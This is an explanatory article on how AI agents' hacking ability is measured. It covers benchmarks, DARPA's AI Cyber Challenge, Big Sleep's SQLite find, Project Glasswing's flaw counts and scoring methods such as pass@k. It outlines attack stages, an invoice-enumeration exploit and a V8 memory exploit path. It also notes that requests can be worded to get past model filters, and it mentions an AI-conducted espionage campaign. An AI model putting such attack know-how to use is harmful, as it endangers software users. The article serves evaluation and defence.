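# Measuring whether AI can find and exploit software vulnerabilities

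## What a test of AI hacking ability consists of

Researchers measure AI hacking ability by having an *agent* attack a computer system in a sealed environment and recording how far it gets. An agent is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, that repeatedly runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and picks the next step. Universities, AI companies and governments have run such tests since 2024, and scores have risen quickly. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

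To interpret a headline score, a reader also needs to know which part of an attack the test covered, what the agent knew at the start, how long it ran, and what the testers counted as success.

### From a flaw to an exploit

An online shop might show each customer's invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number, such as 1042. If the shop's server checks that visitors are logged in but not that the invoice is theirs, anyone with an account can change the number to 1043 and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its makers did not intend. A tester who opens two accounts and uses one to fetch the other's invoice has a *proof of vulnerability* (PoV), an input that triggers the flaw but does not yet benefit an attacker. An *exploit* uses the flaw to do harm. Here it would be a short script that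 tries each invoice number in turn and saves every customer's details.

If other shops run the same software, the flaw will probably get a *CVE* number and a short description in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. CVE-2024-34717, a real flaw much like the invented one, let any user download any invoice anonymously in the shop software PrestaShop. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of GPT-4 agents at the University of Illinois on this flaw and 13 other web flaws.

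In the invoice example, turning the PoV into an exploit takes minutes. But in programs that manage memory directly, such as a video player or the core of an operating system, the PoV is often just a file that crashes the program, and even specialists find it hard to turn a crash into control of the machine. Tests that count crashes therefore measure a quite different ability from tests that count exploits.

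### The stages of an attack

An attack rarely ends with an exploit. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces a typical path, in which the attacker finds a flaw, exploits it, and moves through the network to reach a goal. The attacker crawls a public web application and finds a hidden debugging page that passes commands straight to the server, which gives them a foothold on one machine. They then gain administrator rights there, get past its defensive software, move on to the application and database servers inside the network, and finally control the whole cluster. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides the same process into seven stages.

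Most tests cover one or two of these steps. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, tested whether AI could find flaws in source code. The benchmark ExploitBench gives the agent a vulnerability and asks it to build the exploit. *Capture-the-flag* (CTF) tasks, which require retrieving a hidden string called the flag, usually test one skill at a time. Only a *cyber range*, a simulated network of many machines, requires the agent to chain the steps together.

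The chaining matters because errors compound. If an agent got through each of four stages 80% of the time, and a failure at any stage ended the attack, it would complete 41% of attacks. Skill at one stage also doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often failed to find the hidden pages.

### Five choices that move the score

Every test has a target, information given to the agent, a *scaffold* (the code, prompts and tools around the model), a budget and a check for success. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

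The target probably affects the result more than any other part of the test. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two open models on two sets of CTF tasks under different settings. The choice of task set affected success more than anything else they varied. The target also includes its defences. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, but only 45 of them once the researchers switched on standard protections.

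*AgentCyberRange* shows that the information an agent is given affects its score. The web tasks come at three levels. At the lowest, the agent gets only the application's address. At the next, it learns which pages have flaws, and at the highest, it also learns what kind of flaw each page has. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks with the least information and 33.0% with more concrete hints. On the tasks that involve moving through a network, which use different hints, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

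The design of a scaffold can greatly affect an agent's success rate. Zhu and colleagues built a team in which a planning agent explored a website and sent in specialists for particular kinds of flaw. When they sent in the specialists at random instead, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 13. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the prompt or removing a tool, but the tools they removed overlapped with others. An agent without its Python tool, for example, could still run Python from the command line. Their result shows only that the agent could do without one of two similar tools, which doesn't mean that scaffolds make no difference.

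Testers also set a budget, measured in hours, steps or *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025, a bigger budget seldom improved results much. One of the models in the joint exercise ran out of tokens on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, yet doubling its allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. Newer models benefit more from a bigger budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models they examined were still improving on CTF tasks at the 50-million cap,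 so those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

A token limit affects long tasks most. According to an AISI analysis reported by The Decoder, a task that takes a human expert a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. If so, a limit of 50 million tokens rules out a week-long task, however able the model is. Low budgets are still worth testing because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they indicate what attackers with little money could do, while high budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do.

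The last part of a test is the check for success. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) counts any crash as a success, even one caused by a different flaw from the one the testers had in mind. *ExploitGym* is stricter: the agent must retrieve a protected flag, and a second AI agent then reads the record of the run to confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes under this rule. The flag count is the better measure of whether an agent can break in by any route, while the stricter count is more useful for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is.

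Scores also depend on whether the test gives partial credit. On one AISI range, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the same runs would score 69% with partial credit and 30% without it.

### Two meanings of "zero-day"

In security, a *zero-day* usually means a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, and so have had zero days to fix. A *one-day* is a flaw that is already public but that attackers can still use against anyone who has not installed a fix.

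Testers borrowed the terms "one-day" and "zero-day" from computer security but changed the meaning of "zero-day." In the *one-day setting*, the agent receives the description of a published vulnerability and has to exploit it. In the *zero-day setting*, it receives no such description, even if the flaw has been public for months. All 14 "zero-day" vulnerabilities in the Illinois study had CVE numbers, published between February and May 2024. The researchers picked flaws newer than GPT-4's training data and made sure the agents did not look them up, so the flaws were new to the model.

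A *real zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers did not know of when the agent found it. During the *AgentCyberRange* tests, agents came across one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's Astra model found two in an evaluation built around recently disclosed flaws.

The zero-day setting is easier than it sounds in one respect, because the testers know that the target contains a flaw that someone can find. The answer may also leak to the model if its training data include a description of the flaw. Testing on real zero-days avoids both problems, but nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so testers can't calculate what share of them the agent found.

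### One attempt or five

Agents are erratic. In the joint exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others. Researchers handle this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and compute

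pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. For a whole benchmark, researchers average the result over the tasks.

Suppose an agent breaks into the invented shop in 4 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and only 6 of those groups are all failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 98%. A simpler method treats 40% as the true chance of success and computes 1 − 0.6⁵, which gives 92%. Chen and colleagues showed that this method's estimates are too low on average.

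Zhu and colleagues made pass@5 their main measure because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Their team of agents exploited 18% of the flaws in one try (pass@1) and 42% within five tries (pass@5). If every flaw had an 18% chance of being exploited on each try, five tries would have succeeded on about 63%. The shortfall suggests that successes were concentrated on the easier flaws and that retrying helped little with the rest.

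Retries also cost money, so Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average. At that rate, the ten attempts on the shop would cost $100, or $25 per break-in, which would probably not deter an attacker.

Detection is a bigger obstacle because the formula assumes independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, and a failed attack on a guarded network may alert the defenders and spoil the next one. Pass@1 is then closer to the attacker's real chance of success. Liu and colleagues saw agents trip *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to catch intruders. AISI tested Mythos Preview on ranges with no active defenders and did not penalize it for actions that would have set off an alarm.

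### Ability, uplift and use

People tend to conflate three questions about AI hacking ability. One is what an agent can do alone. Another is *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires a trial in which some human participants have the AI and others do not. An agent's score when working alone can understate or overstate its uplift. An agent that stalls just short of a working exploit scores zero, but Wang and colleagues note that a sophisticated attacker could finish the exploit from its partial work. Conversely, an agent with a high score may add little for a professional who would have broken in anyway.

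What attackers actually do is a third matter. It depends on things no benchmark includes, such as whether stolen passwords still work well enough, so the evidence comes from incidents. Booz Allen cites Anthropic's report of a large espionage campaign in autumn 2025 that AI conducted almost entirely. The report shows that such attacks happen, but not how common they are.

Most of the tests above address the first question, partly because AI companies base decisions on the answer. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way a model can reach the "Critical" level is by finding and building working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, which calls for extra safeguards before release. Governments also want their own measurements, including of foreign models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI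 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of joint British and American testing of a Chinese model. The token budget used in a test can affect whether a model appears to reach a threshold. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards for these measurements, because otherwise they can't tell a refusal from an inability. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without OpenAI's default filters. With the filters on, it built no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases they stopped it before it had used any tools. With them off, it exploited 120 flaws. The unfiltered result measures the model's own ability, and someone who steals a model or words requests to get past its filters gets something closer to that ability. Testers measure safeguards separately. On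 OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

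## Finding unknown flaws in source code

The standard automatic way to find flaws is *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds a target huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Fuzzing raises few false alarms, because each report comes with an input that reproduces the crash. It works poorly when a flaw can be reached only through a strict file format or an unusual setting, because random changes rarely meet those conditions. To show that AI adds something, researchers need to count the flaws it finds and also compare it with fuzzing.

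### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that included small artificial programs with memory flaws. Each model received a program's source code and had to reply with a single input that would trigger the flaw. It couldn't write out its reasoning or run the program. The best scores were 0.05 out of 1 on tests of *buffer overflows*, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and 0.24 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

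Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, thought the format of the test was holding the models back. They built a scaffold, Project Naptime, that let a model make a guess, test it and revise it, as a human researcher would. The model had four tools:

- A code browser showed the source of any function and listed the places that refer to it, so that the model could find its way around a large program.
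- A Python interpreter did exact calculations and built inputs that need precise bytes, which models often get wrong unaided.
- A debugger ran the program on an input, paused it at a chosen line and showed the values in memory there.
- A reporter let the model declare success or give up. When it declared success, a separate controller ran the input to see whether the program really crashed.

The model got up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several ideas within one attempt, but found this very inefficient.

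Google's headline result was a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on the first set and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the second. Those figures combine two changes, the better scaffold and the extra attempts. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo allow a reader to separate them:

| Test | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
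| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Most of the score on buffer overflows came from the scaffold. On memory corruption, the scaffold raised scores only slightly with one attempt and more with twenty. The second row uses a corrected version of the test, because Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs had an unintended crash that was much easier to trigger. Removing that crash lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55.

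The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the program had a vulnerability. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 on the buffer overflow tests.

These results come from models that are long out of date, and even in 2024 Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw and took its input in the same way, whereas in real software much of the work is deciding where to look.

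### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. Its team made the search easier with *variant analysis*, which starts from a known flaw or a recent fix and looks for a similar one nearby. In autumn 2024 the team tried this on SQLite, a widely used database engine.

Google Project Zero published a detailed account of the successful run. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and threw out the trivial ones. They gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the text and description of one change. They asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent flagged possible problems in part of the code that plans database queries. It tried to run the test that came with the change, but the test needed a module that its copy of SQLite lacked. It searched the code for a built-in table to use instead and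 wrote a new query, which eventually crashed the program in a different function from the ones it had flagged.

SQLite normally refers to a column by its position, counting from zero, but uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. The flawed function didn't handle −1, so it could write to a negative position in a short list, just below the list in memory, an error known as a *stack buffer underflow*. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

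Fuzzers had been running on SQLite for years without finding the flaw. This was partly because one standard setup left out the extension that contained the flaw, and another used an older copy of the function. The team then ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the right program and checked that its starting examples included the necessary keywords. After 150 CPU-hours, AFL still had not found the flaw.

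That is only modest evidence that the agent was better. AFL is a poor fit for database queries, because most random changes to a query make it invalid. The Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. They also didn't report how many runs found nothing, so outsiders can't work out a success rate.

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google Cloud credits the combination of the agent and Google's threat intelligence group. According to Techzine, the group's analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing something but couldn't identify the flaw, and Big Sleep then found it. Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. The case is good evidence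 that an agent can help an investigation, but weaker evidence of what Big Sleep could have found without the analysts' clues.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

For a contest, DARPA, the US defence research agency, planted a known number of flaws in real open-source software, which made it possible to calculate a success rate. The contest began with 42 teams, each of which built a system to find and fix flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours.

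*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the final, which had 63 planted flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that a language model could not simply remember the answer. In some tasks the systems had to search a whole codebase. In twice as many, they saw a recent change to the code and had to judge whether it had introduced a flaw, which is close to how Big Sleep began its search. Every scored task came with at least one *harness*, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the software. An attacker might have to find or build such a way in.

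A PoV, usually an input that crashed the program, earned up to 2 points, and a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything earned up to 6. Both were worth less the later they were submitted, falling to half their value at the deadline. The systems could also earn points by judging whether warnings from other security tools were correct and by matching each patch to the right PoV. They lost points for inaccurate submissions.

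DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. One sentence of the announcement still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 80% of the 54 flaws found. The rates pool all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 22 planted flaws and patched 15.

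The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, not per success. Zhang and colleagues report that the winning team used 87% of its $85,000 computing budget and 59% of its $50,000 language model budget. That comes to about $103,000 for 53 projects, or nearly $2,000 each, so DARPA's "task" must be much smaller than a project.

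The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

#### What decided the results

Team Atlanta won with 393 points, against 219 for Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori. Much of the gap arose because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. Without a 16-point penalty for inaccurate submissions, Theori would have come second. The study has several authors from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the telemetry supports its claim that the other systems crashed.

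To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, on the same flaws. It found 34 of the 63, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, about two-fifths of their total. Zhang and colleagues attribute these mainly to the language models, because most teams beat the fuzzer but few had improved their fuzzing in other ways. One team used only ordinary fuzzing and language models and still found several of the 22.

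The models were useful where random changes to inputs fail. They could work out a file format from the code that reads it, then write a valid PDF or spreadsheet containing the harmful part. They could also undo encodings and satisfy text-matching rules to reach a flaw. Fifteen of the 22 were in the tasks that showed a recent code change, so most of the models' successes came when they had a hint about where to look.

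The comparison somewhat favors the fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, three times and for up to six hours, while the contestants had to divide their effort among as many as 55 harnesses per project. Even so, the older method could find over half of the planted flaws, so the 86% does not measure what language models can do alone.

The patch results call for similar caution. When the authors gave two simple AI agents the PoVs and asked for fixes, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, although all had passed the automatic tests. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping how many times a faulty loop could run. The contestants' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%.

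### Flaws found in 2026

In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws. In early 2026, after its work on Naptime and Big Sleep, Google built a new scaffold for its Gemini model to search the code of its browser, Chrome. SecurityWeek reported that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined, and that Google attributed the surge to AI. One flaw, which had been in the browser for 13 years, could let an attacker out of the sandbox, the compartment that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer.

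Smaller companies have also used AI to find unknown flaws. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security company AISLE as saying that its AI system found all twelve new flaws announced in the January 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The largest counts come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

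In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of only some partners, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as expecting the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number, because the partners mostly fix their own code without publishing details.

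*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) provides some independent evidence of a surge. It found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the surge, but the figure doesn't show which of those flaws AI found.

### From suspected flaws to fixes

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and there it publishes every stage of the process. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

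| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Real bugs, including some that others had already reported |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these skipped the outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Any response to the report |
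| Patched | 629 | Fixes that maintainers released, which users may not have installed |

The result varies by a factor of 60 depending on which row is used. Anthropic says the number of patches indicates impact more reliably than the number of valid findings, but the patch count lags behind because patches take a long time to create.

The 94.2% validity rate among reviewed findings may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms prioritize findings that look serious instead of sampling at random. "Valid" findings also include bugs that a project's maintainers will probably never fix, perhaps because the code is normally unreachable. And a real bug may be less serious than the model rated it. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

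VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, is much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, or about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It also counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the criticism with Anthropic's data and concluded that some of it rests on a misreading. For example, the 217 fixes come from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, which withholds many details until a disclosure deadline has passed. Anthropic's overall total is 629 fixes. A count of CVEs also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners fixed quietly in their own products. The low number of exploited flaws is also hard to interpret, because the purpose of finding flaws first is to fix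 them before attackers can use them.

VulnCheck's strongest evidence concerns curl, a common tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had received 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to judge 9. This is one project, but it shows how far maintainers, who judge whether a bug threatens anyone, can differ from an outside firm that checks whether the bug is real.

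Duplicates are another problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November, partly because many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings. Google's security firm Mandiant has seen a similar gap between raw and confirmed numbers. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that Mandiant's tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months. These had led to 12 CVEs, with another dozen on the way.

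The number of confirmed flaws depends on how many reviewers are available as well as on how good the model is, because people do most of the work after discovery. Anthropic says that human triage limits how many flaws it can report, and by May some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed time to write fixes.

DARPA could count how many planted flaws its contestants missed, which was 9 of 63. Because the total number of flaws in Firefox is unknown, nobody can calculate what share of them Mozilla found. If the next model finds fewer, the model may be worse, or Firefox may have fewer flaws left.

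Most of these counts also don't show whether the flaws can be used in an attack. Big Sleep's SQLite crash happened in a test version, where an extra internal check halted the program. Ordinary copies don't have that check, and the researchers, not Big Sleep, had to work out that the faulty write would corrupt a pointer in those copies and was probably exploitable. Anthropic's candidates likewise include crashes that nobody has tried to exploit. In one case, though, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and built an exploit for it. The exploit could forge a security certificate, so that an attacker's copy of a bank's website would look genuine. ExploitGym gives models a known crash and tests how often they can turn it into an exploit.

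## Turning a flaw into a working attack

Early tests of exploitation used web applications, where it is usually clear whether an attack has worked. In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that a GPT-4 agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws on test websites but found only one flaw on about 50 real websites, and that this flaw exposed no personal data. In *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected that the researchers hadn't compared the agent with existing tools such as sqlmap, which already automated some of the same attacks.

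### The one-day study

Two months later, the same group collected 15 published flaws in real software, mostly in web applications, and let an agent read each flaw's description (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The agent was only 91 lines of code and gave a model a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor and web search.

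GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws within five attempts, and 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. One of the two flaws it missed was in an application whose menus it couldn't operate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese. GPT-3.5, eight open models, and the security scanners ZAP and Metasploit exploited none of the flaws. The comparison with the scanners is weak because the researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws and they aren't built to exploit flaws on their own.

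When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate within five attempts fell to 7%, or one of the 15 flaws. They concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But it still identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those, so the descriptions must have helped with the exploits too.

They could have helped by letting the agent look up someone else's exploit. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Rohlf concluded that the agent had probably used them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 a CVE description and no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. This was an informal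 test of a chatbot, but nobody else could run a better one because Fang and colleagues had withheld their code, prompts and logs, citing ethics, and offered only the prompt on request.

Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited 9 of those 11. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the exploits. It doesn't answer Rohlf's objection, because a web search also returns pages written after that date.

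The study does show that GPT-4 could carry out a known attack on a working system. One successful run took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating a WordPress site. Real attackers can search the web too. But the 87% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 could devise an exploit from a description alone.

In the same study, Fang and colleagues made an early estimate of the cost per exploit. An average run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for the 347,000 tokens of web pages and terminal output the model read. Since 40% of runs succeeded, each exploit cost $3.52 / 0.40 = $8.80. They assumed that a human expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25, which is 2.8 times the agent's cost.

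The human figure looks low. For a later benchmark, the Illinois group spent 5 to 24 hours setting up each vulnerable application and reproducing its exploit, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same wage. Much of that time may have gone into the setup, so the two jobs aren't identical. The $8.80 figure also excludes the cost of having people read the logs to check whether each attack had worked.

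### Teams of agents without a description

The team-of-agents study by Zhu and colleagues avoids Rohlf's objection, because its agents got no descriptions of the flaws and didn't look them up. Their 42% success rate within five tries is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could work out an attack than the earlier 87%. A single GPT-4 agent succeeded on only about 4% of tries at the same 14 flaws, while the team succeeded on 18%. The researchers did help the team by supplying user accounts where an attack needed one and giving each specialist agent five or six documents about its kind of attack.

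The team was meant to fix a weakness in the one-day agent, which tended to pick one type of attack and stick with it. One of the specialists handled *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. On its first run against flusity-CMS, a website-building program, this specialist logged in and stopped with a list of ideas. On its second run, it exploited a scripting flaw other than the catalogued one. On its third run, it found the catalogued flaw in a photo gallery add-on.

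Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the system | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists sent in at random, with no planner | 13 times lower | 6 times lower |
| One general-purpose agent in place of the specialists | 2.1 times lower | 50% lower |
| No background documents | 2.1 times lower | 20% lower |

The planner clearly mattered most, but the factor of 13 is imprecise. Five tries at each of 14 flaws makes 70 attempts, and 18% of 70 is about 13 successes. A rate 13 times lower is a single success, so a second success would have halved the factor.

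### CVE-Bench

In both Illinois studies, people decided whether an attack had worked. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) automated that judgment and used more serious flaws, 40 web flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. An agent could succeed in any of eight ways, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. A grading program running next to the application checked for these effects, for example by looking for a new file where users can't write. The researchers also reproduced an exploit for every flaw, confirming that a perfect score was possible.

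The paper tests GPT-4o in three scaffolds, but it is inconsistent about the best result within five attempts. Its results section gives 13% in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, while its introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting.

The general-purpose scaffold AutoGPT did better without the descriptions than with them. In the logged runs without descriptions, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the catalogued one. In one payroll program, the catalogued flaw was on a page listing payroll items, but AutoGPT broke in through the login form. CVE-Bench counts this as a success, but ExploitGym would not.

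Some of the successes also relied heavily on sqlmap, the tool Rohlf had said was missing from the first study. It automates *SQL injection*, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form or web address. The researchers gave the tool to their team of agents, and 68% of the team's zero-day successes were database break-ins.

By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks. Even if the model had failed the other six, it would have solved about 77% of the full set, so the choice of tasks can't explain most of the rise. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the benchmark has changed. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper that shares authors with CVE-Bench, identified errors in the original version that inflated agents' scores, and reported that fixing them reduced the overestimate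 by 33%. The group has since released corrected versions, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the early ones.

### ExploitGym

In programs that manage memory directly, turning a crash into control of the machine usually takes several steps, each of which gives the attacker a little more control over the program's memory. ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether AI can do this with 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript), and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

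The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt to retrieve a flag that it can read only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have.

In one V8 task, the crash appeared only in a version of the program built for debugging. On the normal version, the same input produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 worked out what caused the error and rewrote the input so that V8 read slightly past the end of an object in memory. It extended this to read any memory address, used what it read to locate useful system functions, and then redirected the program to a function that fetched the flag.

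That attack worked only because the researchers had switched off the standard defences. One of these, *address randomisation*, loads code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where to aim. V8 also has a sandbox that limits what a corrupted object can reach. With the defences on, GPT-5.4's exploit failed. The table gives the number of flaws that the three best models exploited without defences, and how many of those they could still exploit with defences on:

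| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks without defences, and GPT-5.5 solved 13.4%. But GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of the three targets, partly because other processes keep changing its memory and a failed attempt leaves few clues.

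The second number in each cell is probably too low. The researchers retested only the flaws that a model had already exploited, which leaves out any that it might have exploited on a second try. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so some of the retests would have failed even without defences. The drop from 157 to 45 therefore somewhat overstates how much the defences helped.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable. Unlike CVE-Bench, ExploitGym does not have a reference exploit for every task. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws, counting some longer runs, so at least that many are exploitable.

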